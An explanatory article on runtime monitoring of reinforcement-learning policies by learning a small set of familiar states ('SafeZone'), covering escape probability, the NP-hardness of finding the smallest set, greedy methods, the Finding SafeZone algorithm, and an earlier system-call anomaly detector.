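# Monitoring a reinforcement-learning policy by flagging runs that leave its usual states

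## Policies, runs and what a monitor can observe

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to take actions that earn a high total reward. Training produces a policy, a rule that picks an action in each situation. Engineers usually freeze the policy before deploying it in a robot, a vehicle or an industrial controller. The frozen policy returns an action for any input, including inputs unlike any in its training. Runtime monitoring means watching such a system while it runs and raising an alert when something looks wrong.

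A deployed policy often passes through the same states repeatedly. In *Finding Safe Zones of Markov Decision Processes Policies*, Cohen, Mansour and Moshkovitz (2023) proposed learning a small set of states that contains most of the policy's runs, and treating a run that leaves the set as an anomaly. They called such a set a SafeZone, where "safe" means familiar rather than harmless. One of their examples is a robot arm that assembles products. The operator should hear about anything unusual during assembly because the product may be faulty, but the arm would hardly be automatic if it called the operator every few minutes.

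### From a decision process to a run

The standard model of a task like this is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states S, a start state s₀, a set of actions A and a transition function P′, where P′(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Training also uses a reward, a number that the agent receives after each action. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Whether this holds depends on what the state includes as well as on the system itself. For example, if a worn gripper drops more parts, the model is wrong unless the state includes wear.

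Take an arm that picks a peg out of a tray and pushes it into a hole in a casing. A crude description needs six states: the peg is in the tray, gripped straight, gripped askew, seated in the hole, jammed, or on the floor. (Realistic descriptions are much longer. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024), in *Can you trust your Agent?*, worked with a simulated arm whose state is a list of 25 numbers.)

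A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action a in each state s. Suppose that with an askew peg the policy regrips 90% of the time and pushes anyway 10% of the time. Regripping straightens the peg with probability 0.95 and drops it with probability 0.05, while pushing seats it with probability 0.6 and jams it with probability 0.4. The chance that an askew peg is jammed one step later is then 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. The same calculation works for every pair of states:

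P(s, s′) = Σₐ π(a|s) · P′(s, a, s′)

The sum runs over all actions, so the actions drop out. What remains is a Markov chain, a system that moves from state to state with fixed probabilities, and because the policy fixes those probabilities it is the Markov chain "induced" by the policy. With invented numbers for the other moves, the arm's chain looks like this:

| Peg now | Straight next | Askew next | Seated next | Jammed next | On floor next |
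|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In tray | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gripped straight | 0 | 0 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Gripped askew | 0.855 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.045 |

A seated, jammed or dropped peg stays where it is until the run ends. The chain depends on the policy as well as the arm. If the policy always regripped an askew peg, no peg would jam, and the same hardware would have different usual states.

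The horizon H is the number of steps in a run. A run, or trajectory, is the sequence of states τ = (s₀, s₁, …, s_H) in one execution, and its probability is the product of its transition probabilities. With H = 3, the run "tray, straight, seated, seated" has probability 0.90 × 0.98 × 1 = 0.882, and the run "tray, askew, straight, seated" has probability 0.10 × 0.855 × 0.98, or about 0.084. Together, these two runs account for nearly 97% of the probability. A SafeZone relies on this kind of concentration, which is harder to get than this toy example with six states and three steps suggests.

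In practice, the engineer doesn't have the table. Cohen and colleagues assume that the learner knows the set of states, the start state and the horizon. It has to learn everything else from sample runs.

### What reaches the monitor

The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) describe a monitor as something that follows an execution step by step and gives a verdict from the information available so far. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, writes this as a function f(τₜ) → {ok, failure}, where τₜ is the sequence of states and actions up to step t. Many monitors instead return a number and raise an alert once it passes a threshold. Bollig also allows an inconclusive verdict, which seems right for a run still in progress, since a peg that has just left the tray may still end up anywhere.

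The monitor does not always receive the true state. In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) describe an autonomous plane approaching a runway with vehicles on it. The risk of a collision depends on where the vehicles are, but the monitor receives only position readings from noisy camera-based sensors. On the assembly line, a camera may record a slightly tilted peg as straight.

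Some faults don't change any visible signal, so no monitor can detect them. Bollig constructs a toy system in which an execution with an error produces the same visible signals as a healthy one. In a factory, such a fault could be a hairline crack inside a machine's casing. In another of Bollig's toy systems, the error always becomes visible eventually, but the delay has no upper limit, which may be no better for an operator who has to act in time.

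Besides states, a monitor may receive actions, rewards or data from inside the policy. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a benchmark for detectors of unusual runs, records the state, action, reward and next state at every step. Haider and colleagues note that the reward signal is usually not accessible after deployment, so a monitor may not be able to use it then. The monitor in *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026) reads the internal activations of robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements.

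*SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) sorts monitors by the access they require. A white-box monitor needs the agent's weights, reward function and training data. A grey-box monitor needs the agent's inputs, outputs and training data, and a black-box monitor needs only the agent's behaviour. The paper counts Q-values, the agent's estimates of the future reward from each action, as black-box information. This is a slightly loose use of the term, since a supplier could easily keep those values hidden.

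By comparison, a SafeZone monitor needs to observe only the sequence of states, not actions, rewards or activations. It also needs a way to tell whether the current state is on its list, which is trivial with six states but much harder when each state consists of 25 continuous numbers.

### After the alert

The mildest response to an alert is to log the run so someone can inspect it later. Cohen and colleagues have the assembly arm notify its operator. For a car, Zolfagharian and colleagues mention handing control to a human driver or applying the emergency brakes. A fallback policy is a simple behaviour that automatically takes control after an alert, and the simplest one is to hold still.

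Holding still does not always prevent a failure. Haider and colleagues trained a simulated arm to pick up a box and carry it to a goal, froze the policy, and then changed the box. They ran 100 episodes for each change and marked an episode as critical if the box fell to the floor, or onto the table from more than 10 cm. Then they replayed each critical episode from the same starting conditions, stopping the arm one step earlier each time until stopping it prevented the fall.

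Such a moment existed in 51 of the 52 critical episodes with a box twice as large in every dimension, on average about 13 steps before the fall. It existed in only 27 of 68 with a box that slid at a constant speed. In the other 41, even a perfect monitor would not have helped with that fallback, presumably because a sliding box can go over the edge whether or not the arm moves.

### False alarms and misses

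A false alarm is an alert on a run that would have done no harm. A miss is a harmful run that the monitor flags too late to act on, or not at all. Researchers measure false alarms as a share of harmless runs and misses as a share of harmful runs. *ReAP* (2026), which presents a failure monitor for robots, combines the two in "balanced accuracy", the average of the share of failing runs that the monitor catches and the share of successful runs that it does not flag. A separate measure covers how early the alert comes.

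The detection rate is a share of the runs that fail and the false-alarm rate is a share of the runs that don't, so a monitor can do well on both even when most of its alerts are false. In the peg example, about 28 runs in 1,000 end with a jammed or dropped peg. If a monitor caught all 28 in time and gave false alarms on 5% of the other 972, about 49 of its 77 calls to the operator would be false.

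Moving the alert threshold lowers either the miss rate or the false-alarm rate at the expense of the other, because the scores of good and bad runs overlap. For example, if the monitor scores each run by how tilted the peg looks, some tilted pegs go in anyway and some straight ones slip out. With a lower threshold, the monitor also raises alerts for slight tilts, so it misses fewer bad runs but interrupts more good ones. A higher threshold does the reverse. The monitor can eliminate misses by always raising an alert, or false alarms by never raising one.

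Jadhav and colleagues distinguish a monitor's threshold from its ranking. The operator picks a target false-alarm rate (they use 10%), which determines the threshold. Ranking is the chance that a failing run reaches a higher peak score than a successful run of the same task, so 0.5 is chance level. Moving the threshold doesn't change the order of the scores, so it can only trade false alarms for missed failures, and reducing both requires better ranking. On recorded runs of real robot arms, a monitor they fitted to one task had a ranking of 0.62 on that task and 0.536 after an unannounced switch of task or policy version. At 0.536, adjusting the threshold mainly changes the mix of false alarms and missed failures.

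A high catch rate means little unless the timing of the alerts is also reported. In one of the simulated test suites of Jadhav and colleagues, a rule based only on elapsed time would have flagged every failure, with false alarms on about 10% of successes, because failing runs continue until the step limit and successful ones stop when the task is done. When the researchers compared runs only up to the length of the shortest one, elapsed time distinguished failures from successes at exactly chance level.

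Researchers also disagree about which runs count as bad. Jadhav and colleagues label a run by whether the robot completed its task, while Zolfagharian and colleagues label it by whether it broke a safety requirement. A run can complete the task and still be unsafe. When Haider and colleagues made the box 20 times heavier, the arm succeeded in 82 of 100 episodes, but 30 episodes included a dangerous drop, so at least 12 of the successful episodes included one. If runs were labelled by task success, an alert on any of those 12 would count as a false alarm.

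### Monitoring a finished policy

Cohen and colleagues distinguish their problem from safe reinforcement learning, which looks for the best policy that meets given safety requirements. Researchers in that field either write the requirements into the objective or constrain the agent's exploration, and both methods require someone to state the requirements beforehand. A monitor is added to a finished policy without changing it. According to Agia, developers usually train the policy first, then test it on cases where it should perform reliably, and use the successful test runs to calibrate the monitor.

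This approach appeals to anyone who buys a policy from someone else and cannot retrain it. However, a monitor based only on normal behaviour will miss unsafe actions that the policy takes routinely. If the arm routinely forces misaligned pegs into their holes, for example, the monitor will not flag it for doing so. A monitor is still useful after safe training. Haider and colleagues observe that researchers evaluate safe training methods almost exclusively in the training environment, while real conditions can change afterwards.

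Methods differ in what they compare a run with. Cohen and colleagues use the policy's own usual states and raise an alert when a run leaves them. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, use written rules and build shields, which block actions that would break a formally stated safety requirement. Mittag and colleagues compare out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors, which score how unusual each time step is relative to ordinary runs. Zolfagharian and colleagues use past failures, training a predictor on earlier runs labelled "safe" or "unsafe".

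It is still disputed whether a monitor can keep its set of familiar states small without raising many alerts, and whether a run that leaves those states is in danger or merely somewhere new.

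## A small set of states as a summary of normal behaviour

An engineer can set up a SafeZone monitor without listing what could go wrong. On the assembly line, a list of hazards would probably include jammed and dropped pegs but might omit a casing that arrives upside down. If the state description records which way up the casing is, the monitor can still flag that run, because it compares each run with the usual ones.

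The usual states depend on the policy as well as the machine, so each policy needs its own set. This set can fit the policy more closely than a rule written for every arm of the same model, but the engineer has to rebuild it after each retraining.

People can also inspect a small set. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a manufacturer could verify that the states in the set comply, which would provide assurance about most products on a much smaller testing budget. They also present the set as a short, readable explanation of the policy that summarises where it goes.

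Two other examples involve no alarm. The first is about where to put roadside units, which are sensors beside the road that communicate with passing vehicles. They add a layer of protection in extreme weather, when a car may drift out of its lane before its own sensors trigger a response. If each area is a state and each commute is a run, a limited budget should go to units in a small set of areas that contains most commutes from start to finish. If regulators then banned driverless travel outside the set, most commutes could still be driverless. In the second example, a company ships a "lite" edition of an office program with only some of its states, and wants most users' sessions to fit inside it.

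In both cases, leaving the set is bad because of what the designer omitted, such as a sensor or a function. For the assembly arm, however, the states outside the set are merely rare, and showing that they are also bad requires separate evidence.

### Escape probability and the smallest set

Let F be any subset of the states S. A trajectory τ escapes F if at least one of its states lies outside F. One such state is enough, and further ones make no difference. The escape probability is

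Δ(F) = Pr[τ ⊈ F]

where τ is a random run of the policy. The coverage of F is 1 − Δ(F), the share of runs that stay inside from beginning to end. Cohen and colleagues call a set ρ-safe if Δ(F) ≤ ρ, and they write k*(ρ) for the size of the smallest such set:

k*(ρ) = min { |F| : F ⊆ S and Δ(F) ≤ ρ }

The set of all states, S, has an escape probability of 0, so it never produces an alert. The empty set has an escape probability of 1, because even the start state lies outside it. A useful set must be much smaller than S and still contain most runs.

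The operator chooses ρ, the largest share of normal runs that may raise an alert. For an arm that assembles 1,000 products in a shift, ρ = 0.01 allows about ten alerts per shift. Raising ρ never requires a larger set of states, because any set that meets a strict limit also meets a looser one.

### Whole runs rather than popular states

Keeping the states that the policy visits most often would be simpler. This minimises the expected number of states outside the set, a problem that Cohen and colleagues describe as related but much easier. But the resulting monitor can be useless, as a small invented example shows.

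A hospital delivery robot starts each run at its dock, s₀, and makes two moves, so H = 2. It goes to a corridor, a₁, with probability 0.4, and from there always to the pharmacy, a₂. It goes to a lift lobby, h, with probability 0.6, and from there to one of six wards with equal probability. There are ten states. The robot visits the dock on every run, the lobby on 60% of runs, the corridor and the pharmacy on 40% each, and each ward on 10%.

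Suppose the set can hold three states. The most visited states are the dock (s₀), the lobby (h) and either the corridor (a₁) or the pharmacy (a₂), which tie. If we choose the corridor, every run escapes, because ward runs escape at the ward and pharmacy runs escape at the pharmacy. So Δ({s₀, h, a₁}) = 1. The set {s₀, a₁, a₂} contains the whole pharmacy run, so only the ward runs escape and the escape probability is 0.6.

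However, the useless set, {s₀, h, a₁}, is better if we count visits. Each run visits three states, and on average two of them are in this set, compared with 1.8 in {s₀, a₁, a₂}. The share of visits that a set contains can differ much more from the share of complete runs it contains when runs are long. If every run has 100 states and exactly one of them is outside the set, the set contains 99% of all visits but no complete run.

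The difference matters for the uses Cohen and colleagues have in mind. They want roadside units to protect a passenger for the entire route. In the "lite" program, the 90% most popular states might not include the one for saving a document, and few people would want an office program that cannot save their work. A manufacturer who tested only the popular states could find that every product passes through at least one untested state.

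The same hospital robot shows how k* behaves. A set with an escape probability below 1 must contain at least one whole run, which takes three states. The best three-state set is the pharmacy run, with a coverage of 0.4. A fourth state does not help, because adding only the lobby or only a ward to the pharmacy run completes no new run, and a set of the dock, the lobby and two wards has a coverage of only 0.2. Coverage next improves at five states, with the pharmacy run, the lobby and one ward. Each further ward adds 0.1.

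| Largest escape probability allowed, ρ | k*(ρ) | States in a smallest set |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3 | Dock, corridor, pharmacy |
| 0.5 | 5 | The same, plus the lobby and one ward |
| 0.4 | 6 | The same, with two wards |
| 0.3 | 7 | The same, with three wards |
| 0.2 | 8 | The same, with four wards |
| 0.1 | 9 | The same, with five wards |
| 0 | 10 | All states |

Leaving out the pharmacy run would not make the set smaller. The dock, the lobby and all six wards also make eight states, but they have a coverage of 0.6, compared with 0.8 for the eight states in the table.

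A simple search that adds one state at a time until no addition lowers the escape probability will stop at three states and never reach the set of five. Cohen and colleagues prove that finding the smallest set is NP-hard in general, so no efficient exact method is likely to exist.

The smallest set may also not be unique. At ρ = 0.5 there are six equally good sets, each containing a different ward. Whichever set the engineer picks, visits to the other five wards raise alerts. The robot goes to all six wards equally often, so these alerts don't indicate anything unusual. Lowering ρ solves this only below 0.1, where the set must include all ten states, because the policy spreads its runs too evenly for a small set to summarise them.

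### Computing the escape probability exactly

Finding the best set is hard, but checking a given set takes little computation if the engineer knows the chain's transition probabilities. Cohen and colleagues build a modified chain that keeps the states in F and replaces all the others with one extra state, the sink. Every transition from F to an outside state leads to the sink, and a run that enters the sink stays there. The escape probability is the probability that the modified chain is in the sink after H steps.

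The calculation is a simple case of dynamic programming, which solves a problem in stages and reuses the result of each. It begins with probability 1 on the start state. At each step, every state passes its probability on to its successors:

xₜ₊₁(s′) = Σₛ xₜ(s) · P(s, s′)

Here xₜ(s) is the probability of being in state s after t steps, and P contains the transitions of the modified chain. For the peg-inserting arm from before, H = 3 and F consists of "in tray", "gripped straight", "gripped askew" and "seated". The sink replaces "jammed" and "on floor".

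| Step | In tray | Straight | Askew | Seated | Sink |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.0855 | 0 | 0.888 | 0.0265 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9718 | 0.0282 |

At step 2, for example, the sink receives 0.9 × 0.02 from straight pegs that fall, and 0.1 × (0.04 + 0.045) from askew pegs that jam or fall. The final entry gives Δ(F) ≈ 0.028.

The rule that nothing leaves the sink is needed to count runs that leave F and later return. Suppose the engineer removes "gripped askew" from F. Most askew pegs still end up seated, a state in F, so a count based only on where runs finish would miss these escapes. In the modified chain, these runs enter the sink at step 1 and stay there. The escape probability rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.118, even though about 97% of pegs still end up in their holes.

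Each step needs at most about |S|² multiplications, so the whole calculation takes O(|S|²H) time. With 1,000 states and 300 steps, that is about 300 million multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do quickly. An engineer who lacks the transition probabilities can estimate Δ(F) by sampling runs and calculating the share that escape.

### Checking a run as it happens

The monitor stores F in a lookup table, looks up the current state at every step, and raises an alert at the first state that is not in the table. It needs no model of the task and no record of the run so far. A single state outside F counts as an escape, so later states cannot change the result.

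A smaller F can give earlier alerts, but it also interrupts many more runs. With the four-state set above, there are about 28 alerts per 1,000 runs, all for pegs that have already jammed or dropped. Removing "gripped askew" from the set raises the total to about 118. About 10 of these warn of a jam or drop before it happens, 18 come as a straight peg falls, and the other 90 are false alarms on pegs that would have ended up in their holes.

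The lookup also ignores order and repetition. If the arm seats a peg, pulls it out, puts it back in the tray and starts again, every state is in the set and the monitor flags nothing. An engineer could define a state as a pair of consecutive positions, and the monitor would then flag an unusual move between two usual positions. But there can be up to |S|² such pairs, so the list can become much longer and harder to inspect.

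One set can serve several policies. Cohen and colleagues treat them as a single mixed policy that draws one of the policies at random, with any chosen weights. If the draw takes place once per run and policy i has weight wᵢ, the escape probability of the mixture is the weighted average

Δ(F) = Σᵢ wᵢ · Δᵢ(F)

where Δᵢ(F) is the escape probability under policy i alone. When the engineer knows each policy's chain, the sink calculation gives each term.

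However, the average escape probability can be low even when every run of one policy leaves the set. Suppose 19 of a factory's 20 arms run one policy, the last arm runs another, and all of them do the same number of runs. A set that contains every run of the first policy and none of the second has an escape probability of 0.05, which looks acceptable, but the last arm raises an alert on every run. If the engineer enlarges the set to stop these alerts, the other 19 arms can start behaving like the last one without raising an alert. It seems wiser to calculate the escape probability for each policy separately before relying on the average.

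### An earlier monitor for computer programs

Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues tried a similar idea in computer security in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (1996). They modelled it on the immune system, which distinguishes the body's own cells from foreign ones. They monitored system calls, the requests a running program makes to the operating system, for example to open a file. They concentrated on programs with full rights over the machine, because an intruder who takes over one can do the most damage.

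They first slid a short window along a record of calls made during normal operation and noted which calls followed which, at each distance within the window. This gave them a database of familiar patterns. They then slid the same window along a new record and counted the patterns missing from the database. In their example, changing one call in a sequence of eight produced 4 mismatches out of a possible 18, or 22%.

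Forrest and colleagues learned from examples for much the same reason as Cohen and colleagues. Other researchers had written formal specifications of what a program may do. By tracing normal runs instead, Forrest and colleagues avoided that work and did not need to know the form of an attack in advance.

The database was small. The main test case was sendmail, a program that delivers email. The researchers wrote 112 test messages to exercise as many normal variations as possible, which produced more than 1.5 million system calls. With a window of six calls, these reduced to about 1,500 database entries. In one stretch of 10,000 calls, virtually no new patterns appeared after the first 3,000. The full sequence of calls in any particular run had probably never been recorded before, but it was made up of familiar short sequences. This is encouraging for SafeZone, which depends on varied runs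 staying within a small set of states.

Forrest and colleagues estimated that the database covered only about 0.00005% of all possible patterns of six calls. They considered the figure somewhat misleading, because sendmail probably could not produce many of the other patterns.

In four runs of an attack that overflowed part of sendmail's memory, between 1.5% and 4.2% of the patterns were unfamiliar. Another successful attack, which exploited an old mail address called "decode", reached only 0.3%. A forwarding loop, in which two accounts keep sending the same mail back to each other, reached 1.8%, even though it was a configuration error that could slow the machines down and not a break-in. The percentage of unfamiliar patterns was therefore a poor guide to how serious an event was, at least in this small sample.

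The experiment does not show how often false alarms would occur. The researchers built the database from sendmail's own test messages and added every mismatch as it appeared, so sendmail had zero mismatches when they compared it with that database. They set no alert threshold, analysed the records only afterwards, and left the test on a busy mail server for later. In the follow-up, *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998) collected normal behaviour from real users as well as from artificial tests. In *The Evolution of System-call Monitoring*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and Somayaji (2008) recalled that the approach had inspired a variety of prototypes.

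The 1996 paper also describes attacks that the method would almost certainly miss. An intruder may seize a file that a privileged program has just created, before the program restricts access to it. If the program detects no error, it makes only its normal calls. An intruder who logs in with someone else's password is also hard to detect this way, because the harm again takes place entirely within familiar behaviour.

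Forrest and colleagues kept every pattern they saw in normal operation, while a SafeZone stays small by leaving out some states that normal runs visit. A SafeZone monitor will therefore flag some normal runs, and the operator accepts these false alarms in exchange for a shorter list. The 1996 database also recorded the order of calls, so it could be used to detect familiar calls in an unfamiliar sequence, which a plain list of states cannot do.

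### What "safe" means

One objection to the name "SafeZone" is that the SafeZone of a policy that routinely does harm contains harmful states. Let p(s) be the probability that a run visits state s. If s is outside F, every run that visits s escapes, so Δ(F) is at least p(s). Every ρ-safe set, including the SafeZone, must therefore contain every state with p(s) > ρ, whether or not that state is harmful.

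Suppose a badly adjusted arm grips every peg askew and immediately pushes, which seats 60% of the pegs and jams 40%. Any ρ-safe set with ρ below 0.4 must contain "jammed", so the monitor never reports a jam. If a technician later repairs the gripper so that it holds pegs straight, the monitor raises an alert on every improved run because "gripped straight" is outside the set.

In the abstract of a 2022 workshop version of their paper, Cohen and colleagues describe a run that is not entirely inside the set as "potentially unsafe" and say it "should be examined". In the 2023 paper, they call a set safe if its escape probability is low, and add "hence escaping is the anomaly". This is more careful, because "safe" then refers only to how often runs leave the set, not to harm. But in the same paper's assembly example, an escape still means that "something went wrong with the product assembly".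 That is stronger than "potentially unsafe", and the definition doesn't justify it. With the three-state set for the peg-inserting arm, about three quarters of the escapes end with the peg properly in its hole.

The better reply to the objection is to inspect F. If someone checks every state in F and finds them all harmless, a run can reach a harmful state only by leaving F. In normal operation, at most a share ρ of runs leave F, and each of them raises an alert. Runs that leave F will still raise alerts if conditions change and escapes become more common, because the guarantee depends only on which states are in F. An inspector would find "jammed" on the badly adjusted arm's list at once. Making inspection possible seems the best reason for wanting a small set, since nobody can carefully check a million states.

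Inspection brings back some of the work that the SafeZone was supposed to save, because someone has to decide what counts as harmful, though only for the states on the list. The alert may also come too late to prevent the harm, as it does for a dropped peg. Inspection misses harm that isn't visible in any single state. For example, three moderate pushes in a row might crack a casing, even though an inspector who looked at each push separately would pass them all.

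## Learning the set from sampled runs

An engineer can check a proposed set quickly, but cannot find a good one by trying every subset, because 1,000 states have about 10³⁰¹ subsets.

### Why the best set is hard to find

Cohen and colleagues show that the problem stays hard even for someone who knows every transition probability. Their proof starts from the NP-hard problem of deciding whether a regular graph contains a clique of k vertices. A graph is regular if all its vertices have the same number of neighbours, d, and a clique is a group of vertices in which an edge joins every pair. Nobody has found an efficient method for this problem, and one would give efficient methods for many other problems, including many in scheduling and routing.

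This becomes a SafeZone problem if each vertex is a state and a run is a two-step random walk (H = 2) from some vertex v. Each step goes to one of the d neighbours with equal probability, so there are d² equally likely walks. For any set F of k vertices that includes v, we can then count the walks that stay inside F.

1. The first step can reach at most k − 1 members of F, because F has only k − 1 members besides v.
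2. From each of these, the second step can again reach at most k − 1 members of F.
3. So at most (k − 1)² of the d² walks stay inside F, and the escape probability is at least 1 − ((k − 1)/d)².
4. F attains this minimum only if v is a neighbour of every other member, and each of those is a neighbour of all the rest. In that case F is a clique.

With ρ = 1 − ((k − 1)/d)², a ρ-safe set of k states exists exactly when v belongs to a clique of k vertices. If we could solve the SafeZone problem efficiently, we could therefore check whether the graph has such a clique by trying each vertex as the start.

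Two small graphs show the difference. Both have six vertices with three neighbours each, and we look for a clique of three, so ρ = 1 − (2/3)² = 5/9. One graph consists of two triangles, with an edge from each corner of one to a corner of the other. A triangle keeps 4 of the 9 walks, which just meets the limit. The other graph has two groups of three vertices and edges only between the groups, so it contains no triangle. Its best set of three vertices keeps only 2 of the 9 walks.

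When H = 1, the problem is easy because the best set is the start state and its most likely successors. It becomes difficult over several steps because the states have to be chosen jointly.

In this proof, ρ depends on the graph and is close to 1 when the clique is small compared with d. For example, ρ is 0.9984 when k = 5 and d = 100. No operator would want a monitor that flags nearly every run, and the proof alone doesn't rule out that the problem gets easier when only a few runs may escape.

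Gollapudi, Kollias and colleagues (2026) ended that hope in *Compact Conformal Subgraphs* while working on a different application, that of finding the smallest part of a road map that contains, say, 90% of the routes drivers take. This is the SafeZone problem with a weighted list of routes in place of a Markov chain. They prove that it is NP-hard for every fixed share of excluded routes between 0 and 1, even if each route has only two elements, like an edge of a graph.

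A two-step chain can reproduce such a list. From the start state, the run moves to a vertex with probability proportional to its number of neighbours, then to one of those neighbours uniformly at random. The run is equally likely to follow any edge, so finding the smallest SafeZone is NP-hard at ρ = 0.01 too.

### Three simple methods

These results rule out an efficient method that always finds the best set, but an efficient method may still find a set close to the best. Cohen and colleagues begin with three obvious methods and show how each can fail. As before, p(s) is the probability that a run visits state s.

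**Thresholding by visit probability.** This method keeps every state s whose visit probability p(s) is at least β. Let F* be a smallest ρ-safe set and k* its size. With β = ρ/k*, a run escapes the kept set with probability at most 2ρ. A run that escapes must either leave F* or visit a state of F* that fell below the threshold. The first happens with probability at most ρ. The second also has probability at most ρ, because there are at most k* such states and each is visited with probability below ρ/k*.

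However, the set can be far too large. Suppose a robot leaves its dock for one of ten nearby rooms, each with probability 0.09, and stays there. With the remaining probability 0.1, it takes one of 11 service tunnels at random, each 100 states long. With H = 100 and ρ = 0.1, the best set is the dock and the ten rooms, so k* = 11. The robot visits each tunnel state with probability 0.1/11, which is exactly the threshold, so the method keeps all 1,111 states.

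Cohen and colleagues prove that the set has at most k*H/ρ states, which would be 11,000 here. Their example meant to show that a set can get that large contains an error, because its branch probabilities add up to 2(1 − ρ), which is more than 1 when ρ is below one half. The tunnel example is a corrected version, and no example with the same k* and H can produce a larger set. Only runs that leave F* visit states outside it. At most a share ρ of runs do so, and each visits at most H such states, so the visit probabilities outside F* add up to at most ρH. At most ρH/β = k*H of these states can therefore reach the threshold. Adding the k* states of F* gives at most k*(H + 1), or 1,111 in the example.

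The **visited set** contains every state that the sampled runs visit. Cohen and colleagues take (k*/ρ) ln(k*/0.005) sample runs. With probability 0.995, these runs visit every state of F* that the threshold method would keep. The escape probability is again at most 2ρ, by the same argument. The set's size is O(k*H ln k*), because a fraction of about ρ of the sampled runs leave F* and each can add H useless states.

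This method would fail if there were a million tunnels instead of 11, still with a total probability of 0.1. The formula gives a sample size of 847 runs. About 85 of them go through a tunnel, nearly always a different one, so the visited set contains about 8,500 tunnel states. The threshold method would do well here because each tunnel is now rare enough to fall below the threshold.

One method selects states separately for each time step, adding them from most to least likely until their probabilities total at least 1 − ρ. It requires a layered chain, in which each state can occur at only one time step. The resulting set has at most k* states, since any ρ-safe set must also contain at least a fraction 1 − ρ of the runs at every step. But a run can escape at any of the H steps, so the escape probability is at most ρH.

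The hospital robot from before either takes the corridor to the pharmacy or goes through the lift lobby to one of six wards. With ρ = 0.5, the method keeps the lobby at step 1, because its probability is 0.6. At step 2 it keeps the pharmacy (0.4) and one ward (0.1). The set has four states, one fewer than the smallest 0.5-safe set, but it omits the corridor, so every pharmacy run escapes. Only runs to the chosen ward stay inside, so the escape probability is 0.9.

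Cohen and colleagues construct a longer instance in which the error builds up over time. At every step, 99% of runs are in a main group of three states, with probabilities of 98%, 0.5% and 0.5%. The other 1% are in a separate group that has one state with a probability of 0.5% and many rarer ones. The method must cover 99% of runs at each step, so it picks the 98% state and any two of the three 0.5% states, one of which may be from the separate group. If so, the set omits a main-group state, and more runs enter that state at each step. With H = 50, about 23% of runs leave the set, although a set of the same size exists that only 1% of runs leave.

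A more careful greedy method deletes the least visited state, discards all the runs through it, and recounts before deleting the next. Gollapudi and colleagues show that this can fail badly too. Suppose one route has 1,000 segments and carries 10% of the traffic, and a hundred other routes have one segment each and carry 0.9% apiece. The long route's segments are the busiest, so the method deletes the short routes first. Even if 20% of the traffic may be left out, it keeps more than 1,000 segments, although the hundred short routes contain 90% of the traffic in only 100 segments.

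### The Finding SafeZone algorithm

The visited set grows too large because a sampled run that adds 100 states counts as much as one that adds a single state. Cohen and colleagues correct this with an algorithm they call Finding SafeZone:

1. Start with F = {s₀}.
2. Sample a run τ and count its new states, new(τ) = |τ \ F|. If there are none, sample again.
3. Accept the run with probability 1/new(τ). If it is rejected, go back to step 2.
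4. Add all the states of the accepted run to F.
5. Estimate Δ(F) as the share of a fresh sample of runs that escape F. If the estimate is at most 2ρ + ε, stop. Otherwise go back to step 2.

Here ε is the estimation error that the engineer tolerates. The algorithm always adds whole runs, so it doesn't get stuck at the hospital robot's three-state set. It doesn't need k* or the transition probabilities as inputs. If the engineer knows the transition probabilities, they can replace the estimate in step 5 with the exact sink calculation, and then the algorithm stops at 2ρ.

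Take the hospital robot with ρ = 0.2 and exact escape probabilities, so that the algorithm stops once Δ(F) is at most 0.4. One possible sequence of accepted runs is this:

| Accepted run | New states | Chance of acceptance | Size of F afterwards | Δ(F) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Start) | – | – | 1 | 1 |
| Lobby, ward 3 | 2 | 1/2 | 3 | 0.9 |
| Lobby, ward 5 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Corridor, pharmacy | 2 | 1/2 | 6 | 0.4 |

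After the first ward run, the lobby is in F, so a run to any other ward adds only one new state, while the pharmacy run adds two. The next sampled run goes to the pharmacy with probability 0.4 and to one of the five remaining wards with probability 0.5. The probabilities that the run is both sampled and accepted are 0.2 for the pharmacy and 0.5 for the wards, so the next run added to F is a ward run with probability 5/7.

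The algorithm ends with six states in 5 cases out of 7, and with seven to nine in the rest. The average, about 6.5, is smaller than k*(0.2) = 8, which is possible because the algorithm may let twice as many runs escape.

The acceptance step matters much more with the million tunnels. A run to a new room adds one state, so the algorithm always accepts it. A tunnel run adds 100 states, so the algorithm accepts it with a 1% chance. The algorithm stops after collecting nine of the ten rooms, which takes about 21 sampled runs on average. By then it has usually added no tunnel states, but occasionally it has added a whole tunnel, so the average is about two. The expected size of the set is about 12 states, compared with about 8,500 for the visited set.

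### Why the set stays small

The proof compares F with F*, a smallest ρ-safe set. A state is good if it is in F* and bad otherwise. F can gain at most k* good states, because F* has only k* states. So it is enough to show that each accepted run adds, on average, at least as many good states as bad ones.

Let Z be the probability that the algorithm accepts a sampled run. The probability that the next accepted run is τ is then

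Q(τ) = Pr[τ] / (Z · new(τ))

for each run τ that escapes F. To get the expected number of states that a group T of runs adds, multiply Q(τ) by new(τ) and sum over the group. The factor new(τ) cancels, which leaves

Pr[τ is in T and escapes F] / Z

The number of new states no longer appears. The algorithm accepts long, wasteful runs less often than short ones, so a group of long runs adds no more states on average than an equally likely group of short ones.

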